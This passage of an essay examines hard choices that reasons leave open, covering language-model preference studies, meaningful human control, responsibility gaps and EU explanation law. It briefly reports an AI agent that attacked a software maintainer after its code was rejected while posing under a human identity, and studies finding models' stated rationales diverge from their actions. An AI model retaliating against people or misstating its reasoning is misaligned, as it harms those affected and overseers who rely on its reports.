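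Using an AI system as the annotator does not remove the discretion. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's published account of training a model with a written constitution, in which the model applies one of the constitution's principles each time it compares two answers. They note that the principle is chosen at random, so if two principles conflict, the winning answer may depend on which one is selected.

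Even if annotators resolve conflicts carefully, the finished model may resolve them differently. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how strongly each annotator or model favoured them, then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that each model put in the opposite order from the human ranking. It was 14 and 21 per cent for the two reward models they trained on the human choices in HH-RLHF. For the language models they then trained with those reward models, it was 71 per cent for Llama-3 and 44 per cent for Mistral, slightly higher than before that training.

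### Language models and incomplete preferences

Unlike a weighted sum, a language model's output can describe a choice as hard. Wang doesn't think this solves the Identification Problem. A model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona predicts what a decision-maker might say, but it has no interest in good seafood or saving money. On Wang's view, the output is advice rather than a choice. Wang adds that no study has shown that language models can identify incommensurable options, and that studies modelled on economics assume the model always has a preference or is indifferent.

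Some tests from 2026 still assume that either one option is better or the two are equal. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tells the model that it must choose, and counts replies such as "undecidable" or "incomparable" as violations of completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that the model's reply is one of the options offered. A model that correctly said neither option was better and the two were not equal would score lower on both tests.

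Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 language models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking one value when comparing values in the abstract. The models gave these neutral answers in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Much of their apparent decisiveness in other tests may therefore come from prompts that require a choice. But "equal" describes a tie and "depends" suggests that more context is needed, so neither answer identifies reasons underdetermination. A model that always answers "depends" also doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones.

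Another approach is to improve one option and see whether the choices change. A model that selects A over B should normally also select an improved A over B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 statements describing outcomes, each rewritten in three weaker and three stronger versions. Sixteen model configurations chose between each version and 30 other statements. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences of choices stayed the same or moved in the statement's favour with every improvement, and the best configuration reached 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

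Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models' values are incoherent. But the traveller with no preference between Iceland and Seoul could also choose Iceland over Seoul one day and later choose Seoul over a slightly better week in Iceland. Both choices would be permissible, and they look inconsistent only if both express preferences. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where one might expect more open choices. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in their training data, but a test that forces every choice cannot show whether the inconsistency comes from those contradictions or from open choices.

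Decision theorists can represent an undecided person as a committee whose members rank the options differently. If a model's preferences are incomplete, its choices might similarly reflect several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found some support for this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies in the models' choices, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better. For the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one to almost five, depending on the model.

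However, Chawla and colleagues also sometimes found several rankings for questions with a correct answer. One model had almost five rankings of cities by population. That model was presumably making mistakes, since the populations have only one order. Finding several rankings in a model's choices is therefore poor evidence that the reasons permit more than one.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for the idea. They gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. Of the 60 resulting sets, 36 fitted a single ranking loosely, meaning the model followed it at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 fitted a ranking that the model followed at least nine times out of ten, and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the two options changed the pattern in 26 of 30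 comparisons. This suggests some of the variation comes from how the prompt presents the options, though Chawla and colleagues still found inconsistencies when they held the wording and order fixed.

These experiments measure what a model selects. If Wang is right that such models are advisers, it matters more whether they detect when someone else's preferences do not settle a comparison. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested this with four models. Each model was given a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some cases the ranking did not determine the answer, because neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item.

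The models almost always answered anyway, choosing the bundle with the person's favourite item. They did this even when the favourite came alone and the other bundle had 20 items, and they rarely stated their assumption. This is like hiring whoever has the most experience and considering promise only to break ties. When Hosseini and colleagues added a "not enough information" option, some models did better, but on another task one of them began to choose it even when there was enough information to answer. The test shows that an adviser can impose a ranking without telling the person who asked. It does not show whether the models can recognise reasons underdetermination, because what was missing was information about someone's preferences.

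Even a model that recommends nothing may influence a hard choice. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people in the United States talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes about a dilemma between competing values. The instructions prohibited the models from advocating values, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. The conversations still temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards personal concerns. When both options are eligible, a small shift in how much someone cares about her own interests could determine which she chooses.

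## Human control and answerability when reasons do not settle the matter

Suppose the employer hires Ben because the program put him first. The decision is formally hers, but she may not know that a slightly different weight on experience would have put Ana first. If Ana asks who decided against her and why, the employer may have little to say. Philosophers of technology have a standard for judging whether people in the employer's position are really in control, called meaningful human control, which began as a demand about weapons.

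### Tracking and tracing

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s, campaigners and several governments demanded that people stay in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. The demand won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose only task is to push a button whenever a light goes on controls very little.

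Their model is a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. The process behind her decision must respond to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would lead her to do so. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this test if he stays indoors while a person in the street needs his help, even though he knows he should go out. A person's decision process must also be her own, which rules out a brainwashed person who responds to someone else's reasons.

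Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both ideas to machines together with the people who design and use them. Their tracking condition requires such a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. A system can give right answers without tracking. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classified new pictures without fail, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

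The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that other people may legitimately react to her because of those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink. With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to a different person, such as a designer or an inspector.

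An organisation cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone as responsible. Military procedures might make a commander formally responsible for an autonomous weapon, but she lacks meaningful control if she cannot judge how it will behave. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is to blame for the result.

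### Three proposals about tracking

Kozlovski divides tracking into identifying the relevant reasons and using their relative weight to work out what to do. He examines three proposals for how a system might do this and argues that none deals with reasons underdetermination.

Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes that systems should track normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action, and ignore the motivating reasons on which people act. He argues that theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's have to concern normative reasons, because manipulated people still act on beliefs and desires but fail to recognise the good reasons they have. His proposal has a clear advantage in hiring. If an employer wants to hire only men, a program that carried out her wish would track her motives but not any reason that bears on the job.

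Kozlovski replies that it can be wrong for a machine to disregard bad motives. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is not obvious that the car should refuse. His more important objection is that normative reasons themselves often leave a choice open. The reasons for law and for the clarinet are all good, so a system that ignored bad reasons would be no closer to choosing between the two careers.

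Another proposal, by Siebert and colleagues, is to set explicit moral limits on what a system considers, which they call a moral operational design domain. Kozlovski suggests that a self-driving car's domain might keep it off lawns except in emergencies and prevent it from evaluating the passenger's choice of destination, so it would take the gambler to the casino. A hiring program's domain might exclude applicants' names and addresses. This would be sensible, but Ana would still have more experience and Ben more promise. The designers could settle the choice by narrowing the domain to experience, where Ana leads 8 to 5, but they would be discarding a relevant reason, because promise also matters for this job.

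Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ordering reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. When a driver steers right, her most immediate, or proximal, reason may be that she intends to leave the motorway. Her more remote, or distal, reasons may be that she plans to get home, wants to go to bed early and aims to do well at work. In a simple version of their rule, the system follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a driver called Lucy wants to steer for herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her wish to steer conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes back control.

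Kozlovski notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio speak of giving each reason a "proximity value". If this is a numerical score, the system can compare any two reasons exactly, but only because its designers have invented a unit that may not measure anything real, like the "Justone" for justice. He considers it absurd to score everything that bears on how an officer should respond to a mutiny and then calculate the ideal punishment.

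This criticism may rest on too strong a reading of the word "value". The simple rule requires only an ordering of reasons by how distal they are, not a unit of measurement. But an ordering does not always settle the choice. Urgency and likely years of life are both general aims of a transplant service, and neither seems more distal than the other, so the rule would not choose between two patients. Where one reason is more distal, the rule gives it absolute priority, even though a more distal reason does not always matter more. Absolute priority makes sense when the distal reason is Lucy's safety, but less sense for an employer, who would not let a trivial benefit to her long-term plans outweigh a serious problem next week.

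### Staying among the eligible options

Defenders of tracking can reply that Kozlovski demands too much of it. If the reasons permit hiring either Ana or Ben, a program that ranks one of them first has done everything the reasons require. Similarly, Raz's would-be clarinetist can be responding to reasons even though he could just as reasonably have gone into law. On this view, a system tracks reasons as long as it chooses an eligible option.

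The reply is largely right, but tracking also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Suppose a program gives experience a weight of 0.9, outside the admissible range of 0.4 to 0.7. It ranks Ana, who is eligible, first among the four original applicants. But if a fifth applicant scores 8.5 for experience and 3 for promise, the program ranks her above Ana, by 7.95 to 7.70, although Ana beats her at every admissible weight. The program's first result was acceptable, but it used the wrong standard to reach it, as the program that detected snow did.

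A fixed weight inside the admissible range does not have this problem. Whatever the pool, the applicant who ranks first at a weight of 0.55 is best under at least one admissible weighting. So an ordinary weighted score can consistently select an eligible option, even though it cannot represent that a choice is open.

A harder case is a program that calculates the totals at every admissible weight and, if more than one candidate could come first, selects a man. Here it hires Ben. Everyone it hires is eligible, and this would still be true if the applicants' scores changed. But it uses the applicants' sex, which is no reason to hire anyone. A program must therefore choose an eligible candidate without relying on facts that should play no part in the choice. One test is whether it would still have put Ben first if he had been a woman with the same scores.

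Kozlovski says that an appropriately responsive system decides on the basis of relevant reasons rather than by a random or arbitrary process. That is a reasonable requirement for deciding who is eligible. But once only Ana and Ben remain, the program cannot meet it, because the relevant reasons do not settle the choice between them. Using a fair lottery at that point would not make the program any less responsive to reasons.

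Reasons underdetermination therefore does not make tracking impossible. Kozlovski is still right that the three proposals are incomplete, because none specifies which options are eligible or what may settle the choice between them. The designers have to decide both, and they cannot derive either decision from the applicants' scores.

### Herbert and the three senses of responsibility

Tracing depends on what it means for a person to be responsible. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of responsibility with the example of Herbert, an executive who has the final say over his company's hiring. Herbert interviews the applicants, ranks them, offers the job to Abigail and rejects April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel concludes that Herbert was responsible for the discrimination.

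The panel might mean that Herbert is accountable, in that he knew enough and had enough control to deserve blame or punishment. It might mean that he is answerable, because he made the decision and is the person who can explain and justify it. Or it might mean that the decision is attributable to him, because it expresses his own values and so reflects on the kind of person he is.

In a version of the case by Baum and colleagues (2022), Herbert rejects April on the recommendation of a decision support system. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited and Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. It is also a black box, so he cannot see the reasoning behind its recommendations. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that he lacks the knowledge required for direct moral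 responsibility.

Kozlovski adds that Herbert is not answerable either. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system made it, so he is in effect a messenger. It would also be unfair to attribute the discrimination to his character, because his decision did not rest on any prejudice of his own.

Philosophers call this situation a responsibility gap, in which something has gone wrong but nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn from experience. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. The case shows only that Herbert is not directly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check reasonably easy. If the accrediting body never compared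 applicants who differed only in ethnicity, much of the responsibility may trace back to it.

Baum and colleagues recommend that decision support systems give reasons, as human experts do, and say how strong each reason is. Kozlovski sees two difficulties. A system may combine thousands of variables that each contribute very little, so picking out a few would be misleading. And if the values at stake have no common unit, assigning exact strengths may impose a structure that the decision does not have.

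The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. Kozlovski quotes a warning by Barez and colleagues (2025) that the reasoning that language models write out can be convincing without reflecting how they reached their answers. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the actions selected by three small models diverged systematically from the models' stated rationales.

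### The banana and the pear

Kozlovski's main argument would apply even if the explanation were accurate. He imagines an AI meal planner that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, and the planner answers no. It also denies that soft fruits are better than crunchy ones or that the user would like the banana more, and it agrees that there are good reasons to select the pear. It selected the banana simply because the banana is creamy, which baffles the user.

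Creaminess is a reason to choose a banana, and it may be enough to show that a banana is an acceptable dessert. But it does not explain why the planner chose the banana over the pear. So according to comparativism, the theory Kozlovski works within, it does not show that the choice was rational.

The same gap is more serious when a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. If the only explanation it offers the doctor is A's age, she can tell B that age favoured A, but not why age outweighed the facts in B's favour. Kozlovski concludes that the doctor is answerable only if she has clear information about the trade-offs the designers built into the system.

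He thinks accountability is less affected. Knowing that the recommendation did not rest on bad or clearly wrong reasons may be enough to decide whether anyone deserves blame, and a simple explanation might show this. If A was an eligible recipient, the doctor did nothing wrong by giving A the organ.

Attributability is harder to preserve. Kozlovski draws on Zeiser (2024), who asks whether the value judgements a decision expresses are those of the person who made it. When one patient is clearly the better candidate, any competent doctor would choose him, so the choice reveals little about the individual doctor. When the reasons leave the choice open, it may depend on whether she prioritises urgency or years of life. Chang thinks such choices allow people to commit themselves to something. But if the doctor accepts a recommendation without knowing which priority it reflects, she acts on a value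 judgement that may not be hers. Kozlovski also suggests she may be reluctant to contest the recommendation, since several options are reasonable. She might notice if a program recommended an unsuitable patient, but recommending either of two eligible patients will not look like a mistake.

It is less clear that a decision about an organ ought to express the doctor's own values. If the hospital has decided to put urgency first and the program applies that rule, the value judgement is the hospital's. Patients may well prefer this to depending on the values of whichever doctor is on duty. The problem is greater if the designers set the priority and neither the doctor nor the hospital knows about it, because the decision then expresses a value judgement that nobody at the hospital has made.

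### What answerability requires

One could reply to Kozlovski's argument that people cannot do any better. The would-be clarinetist can say what draws him to music, but he cannot show that music was the better career. Bridges's driver, who went downtown for a haircut, may be unable to say why she did not take the train. If we accept such answers from people, it seems unfair to expect more from a program or the doctor who uses one.

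This reply shows that answerability cannot require proof that the chosen option was better, because nobody can honestly give such proof when the reasons do not settle the choice. But naming one attraction of the chosen option may still not be enough. The clarinetist's choice mainly affects his own life, whereas patient B has lost out on an organ and has a stronger claim to know why.

To show B that A was an eligible recipient, the doctor needs to explain what counted in A's favour and why nothing about B's case ruled A out. She cannot truthfully say that A was the better candidate, but she can say how the hospital chose between them, whether by a rule, a weighting, a lottery or her own preference. This would be a contrastive explanation, since it explains why A got the organ rather than B, but it would not imply that A had the stronger claim.

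The employer can give Ana an explanation of this kind by telling her which weight the program used and admitting that another permissible weight would have put her first. The employer would then have fully explained why the program ranked Ben above her, without claiming that he was the better candidate.

The meal planner could have avoided the confusion in the same way, by telling the user that both fruits were suitable and that it chooses at random in such cases. She would then have understood why she was getting a banana. She was confused because the planner gave creaminess as its whole explanation while denying that creaminess made the banana the better choice.

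So Kozlovski is right that the doctor needs to know about the built-in trade-offs, but the doctor needs this knowledge to say truthfully what settled the choice, not to show that A was better. People should meet this standard too, although they often do not know what swayed them and may invent a reason afterwards. A program with recorded weights can have an advantage here, because someone can look up the weights.

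Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random, and so has to accept that others will hold her accountable for it. A doctor is in a similar position if she knows that the program always puts urgency first when either patient would be an eligible choice. But a doctor who thinks the program has identified the better patient does not know that the reasons left the choice open. The tracing condition already requires someone to understand what the system can do. For programs that rank people, this should include understanding that a higher rank may not mean a better candidate.

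Accountability also depends on knowing what settled the choice, more than Kozlovski allows. Suppose April and Abigail were both eligible, Abigail had more experience and April more promise, and the system chose Abigail because of its bias. "Abigail has more experience" would be true and a good reason to hire her, but it would hide the discrimination. Kozlovski mentions a related case in which April turns out to have forged her diploma, so there was a legitimate reason to reject her. He sets it aside because the system would have reached the right decision only by coincidence. But when reasons leave a choice open, there will nearly always be a good reason for whichever option wins. A panel that wants to know whether anyone deserves blame therefore has to find out what settled the choice, just as April does.

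### Danaher's defence of responsibility gaps

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome, whereas most writers on the subject want to close them or deny that they exist. He focuses on tragic choices, in which obligations or values conflict so that a person must sacrifice one of them whatever she does.

Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing these conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If I believe I got married on a Friday and then learn it was a Saturday, my old belief disappears. But if I want to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York, I may go to Aruba and still regret missing New York. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients may still feel that she failed the other.

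Tragic choices differ from cases of reasons underdetermination, although the organ case could easily be both. The choice between a banana and a pear may be open without being tragic, while a doctor may be right to save one patient and still feel that she failed the other.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can convince themselves there is no real conflict, which saves them distress but depends on ignoring the truth. They can take responsibility for the choice, which develops their moral agency but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate the choice to someone else, who then bears the burden. Facebook, for example, employs moderators to judge disturbing content so its users do not have to see it, and the moderators have reported that the work is traumatic.

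Danaher assumes that present machines do not suffer in this way. Delegating a tragic choice to one could therefore spare everyone the distress, but only if people accept that neither the machine nor anyone else is responsible for how it resolves the conflict. He limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people trust to be reliable and to take account of the moral trade-offs. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

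Danaher considers the objection that a lottery would be simpler. He agrees that lotteries are often appropriate, for instance when sailors on a sinking raft must decide who goes overboard. But someone dividing funding among hospitals may want a system that weighs many considerations before settling the choice.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that delegating a choice does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. Hospital managers who would have been responsible for allocating resources themselves are still responsible when they hand the job to a machine. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is painful. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may do well to ask an arbitrator so that they no longer have to resolve the conflict themselves. Danaher also doubts that people should bear responsibility for the outcomes of tragic choices,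 since such choices may have no correct answer.

Danaher makes a good case about blame. If A and B were both eligible for the organ, B has no grounds for wanting the doctor punished, and it is better if the doctor does not torment herself. But B can accept that nobody did anything wrong and still want to know what settled the choice. An arbitrator can explain how she divided a field even if neither farmer deserves blame for the result. Danaher's argument supports a gap in accountability much more than a gap in answerability.

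He goes further and suggests that opaque systems may sometimes be preferable, because explicit trade-offs make tragic choices harder to bear. This is hard to reconcile with his condition that people should delegate only if they are confident the system accounts for the trade-offs. Opacity also spares the doctor at the expense of B, who loses the organ and gets no explanation. A rule or lottery that the hospital announced beforehand would relieve the doctor of much of that burden and still give B an explanation.

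Organisations could also misuse Danaher's argument. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their responsibility by handing decisions to a machine. Their example is Facebook, which appealed to the complexity of its algorithms to deny responsibility for antisemitic advertising on its platform. Danaher replies that nothing of value is lost if the choice really is tragic, but he wants people to establish this openly before they delegate. He suggests that if a delegated decision causes serious unexpected harm, social insurance funds could compensate the victims without holding any individual liable.

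Drawing on earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements may leave nobody able to answer for a decision. In one publicly documented incident, an AI agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer after code it had submitted was rejected. The agent operated under a human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Interviews and a single incident cannot show how common this is, and the agent's choice was not tragic. But the paper also cites research suggesting that some organisations benefit from such gaps and present AI as objective to protect themselves. A hospital that wanted to avoid awkward questions would have the same incentive to call its allocation decisions tragic, so it should not be the only judge of whether they are.

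## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A hospital or employer can tell someone it didn't choose what settled the choice without pretending that the winner was better. But it may prefer to say very little, so the person may need a legal right to an explanation. That right could entitle Ana to know why the employer chose Ben over her, or only to an account of the factors and method behind the result. From a thin account, she might learn only that the employer considered experience and promise, which she probably knew already.

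### Reviewing official decisions

Judges reviewing public officials' decisions often do not ask whether the official found the one correct answer. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this approach in detail in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Reid, Taylor and Jordan recount in *The spies who saved judicial review* that Vavilov was born in Canada and discovered at 16 that his parents were undercover Russian spies. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on a rule that excludes the children of certain foreign officials. The Court found the Registrar's decision unreasonable and held that Vavilov was a citizen.

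Law Times describes a reasonable decision as one that is "justified, transparent and intelligible" in light of the relevant law and facts. Judges examine both the official's reasoning and the outcome, but do not ask what they would have decided themselves. Under an earlier Canadian case, *Dunsmuir* (2008), judges asked whether the outcome fell within a range of acceptable ones. The majority in *Vavilov* told judges to start from the official's reasons instead of working out that range themselves. Judges still insist on the correct answer to some questions, such as what the constitution means or where one tribunal's powers end and another's begin.

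Suppose a Canadian public body has one training grant to award, and Ana and Ben apply with the same scores as before. If the law lets the body choose the weights, it does not have to prove that Ben was the better applicant. It can state that it weighted experience and promise equally, explain why it thought this suited the grant's purpose, and show that Ben scored higher overall as a result.

The public body cannot, however, rely on just any good reason for choosing Ben. The majority held that when officials have to give reasons, those reasons must themselves justify the decision. It is not enough that other reasons could have justified it, and a court should not replace a flawed reason with a better one of its own. So if the public body rejected Ana because of a prejudice, it should not be able to defend the decision later by citing Ben's promise.

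The majority also expected officials to address the main arguments people put to them and to explain any departure from their usual practice. If Ana had argued that experience should count for more, the public body could not answer her just by saying that it had considered both criteria. It would have to explain why it gave experience only half the weight, though it would not have to prove that 0.5 was better than 0.6. So *Vavilov* can require something close to a contrastive explanation, but mainly when the applicant has argued for a different choice or the body has departed from its usual practice.

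Two of the nine judges, Rosalie Abella and Andromache Karakatsanis, thought the majority gave judges too much room to substitute their own decisions for those of experts, according to a plain-language summary from the Supreme Court of Canada. This worry is realistic for open choices, because nobody can show that a weight of 0.5 was uniquely right, and a judge who would have preferred 0.6 can always find the reasons for 0.5 incomplete. The approach works only if judges accept a sensible reason for the weight without requiring proof that every other weight would have been wrong.

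### When a score counts as the decision

Private employers and lenders do not usually face this kind of review, but in the EU they have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

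The word "solely" could make these rights easy to avoid. A company that calculates scores can say that its customers make the decisions, and the customers can say that a member of staff approves each one. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.

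SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, as the National Law Review reports. The Court held instead that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise OQ might have had nobody to ask, because SCHUFA would have denied making the decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

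By the same reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants for employers may be making automated decisions, even if a manager signs every offer. This is an inference, because the judgment was about credit scores, and "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. But a ranking is especially likely to be decisive when the reasons do not settle the choice, since, as Kozlovski suggests, people may then be reluctant to contest it. An employer who sees that Ana and Ben are both eligible, and then decides for herself, probably does not draw strongly on the ranking.

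### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court explained what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court observed that this information did not fit the original assessment.

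The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She needed to understand the reasons for the decision to contest it. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so the agency could not meet its duty merely by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended much fuller disclosure. He wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that it treated alike. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court did not adopt these recommendations as a general minimum.

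The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had attributed to equal weighting, though the judgment does not say that every company must disclose its exact weights. Still, it would be strange if a company could leave out the weighting when the weighting decided the result. If the program is simple, the company can easily give this information, for example by writing that "experience counted for 55 per cent and promise for 45". This is harder when a program combines thousands of variables, and the company may then be able to describe only its main criteria and their rough importance.

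Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision at all by calling their weights a trade secret. The Court held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case balancing. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would matter to Ana because a full account of why she lost includes Ben's scores.

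Even so, the right to an explanation does not require a company to defend its weights. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached its result, but the judgment mentions no duty to explain why it chose that method over another reasonable one. This may matter less for a credit score, because the score predicts whether someone will pay, and records of past customers can show that a weight makes the predictions worse. Records of past employees can show which qualities go with good sales, but not how much an employer ought to value sales compared with, for example, training junior staff. Ana could use her right to contest the decision to argue for a different weight, but Article 22 does not specify what the employer would have to say in reply.

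### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes how different facts would have led to a different result, such as "If you had earned €3,000 more, we would have approved the loan." In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result.

This would spare CK from having to understand the formula, and it might help her discover a factor that should not have counted. Her sex and address were among the data that the expert thought the agency should disclose. If she learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she would have strong evidence of discrimination.

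Counterfactual explanations are less helpful to someone who lost because of a weight. Suppose the employer's program gives experience a weight of 0.55, which puts Ben narrowly ahead. Three different changes would each have put Ana first:

| Change | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.65 | 6.80 |
| Ana's experience rises from 8 to 8.5 | 6.93 | 6.80 |
| Ana's promise rises from 5 to 5.5 | 6.88 | 6.80 |
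| Weight on experience rises from 0.55 to 0.60 | 6.80 | 6.60 |

The Court had in mind changes to personal data, such as Ana's experience and promise. The weight given to experience is not a fact about Ana, so an employer could truthfully tell her that half a point more experience would have got her the job, without mentioning that she would also have got it with no change to her experience or promise if experience had counted slightly more.

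Ana might be able to work out the weight herself. With experience weighted at 0.55, she needed about 0.27 more points for experience or about 0.33 more for promise to tie with Ben. The ratio between these two numbers is the ratio between the weights, so she could calculate that experience counted for 55 per cent. This works because the program adds up weighted scores, and it would fail for a more complicated formula. She also could not learn from this calculation that 0.60 was a permissible weight, because that depends on what the job requires.

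A counterfactual that leaves out the weight can also mislead Ana about why she was not chosen. It suggests that she fell short and should get more experience, although she was already eligible. CK's case was simpler because the phone company was assessing CK alone, not choosing between customers. Ana's result also depended on Ben's scores, so gaining half a point of experience might not help her against a different rival.

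### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many that recruiters use to evaluate applicants. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

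This duty concerns design and use. It does not give Ana an explanation, but it could help the employer give her one. An employer who takes Ben's higher score as proof that he is better has misinterpreted the output, so one can reasonably argue that Article 14 requires the program's makers to warn employers against this mistake. That requirement is not in the article's text, and a company could equally argue that an employer who knows how to read the score and can reject the recommendation has all the oversight the law requires.

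Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover an employer who thinks carefully about a program's ranking before deciding. The employer must explain what part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken".

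The article does not define "main elements". On a narrow reading, the employer need only say that the program ranked the applicants on experience and promise, and that she reviewed the ranking and chose Ben. Ana would still not know what settled the choice. On a broader reading, anything that decided the result is a main element, so the employer would also have to disclose the weight, or her own preference if she departed from the ranking. This reading fits the article's purpose better, since an explanation that omits the deciding factor is hardly "meaningful". But even then, the employer would not have to show that Ben was the better candidate or that her weight was the only reasonable one.

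Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, and excludes those for critical infrastructure. Software that ranks transplant patients might instead count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the patient who did not get the organ would then have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

### Which rules apply now

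The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, before they took effect. For systems on the Annex III list, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. It is not among the postponed provisions, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027. The right arguably already exists because Annex III names the relevant uses. Under the AI Omnibus, however, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after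 it. The only general exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer who keeps using an older program unchanged may therefore avoid Article 86 even after December 2027.

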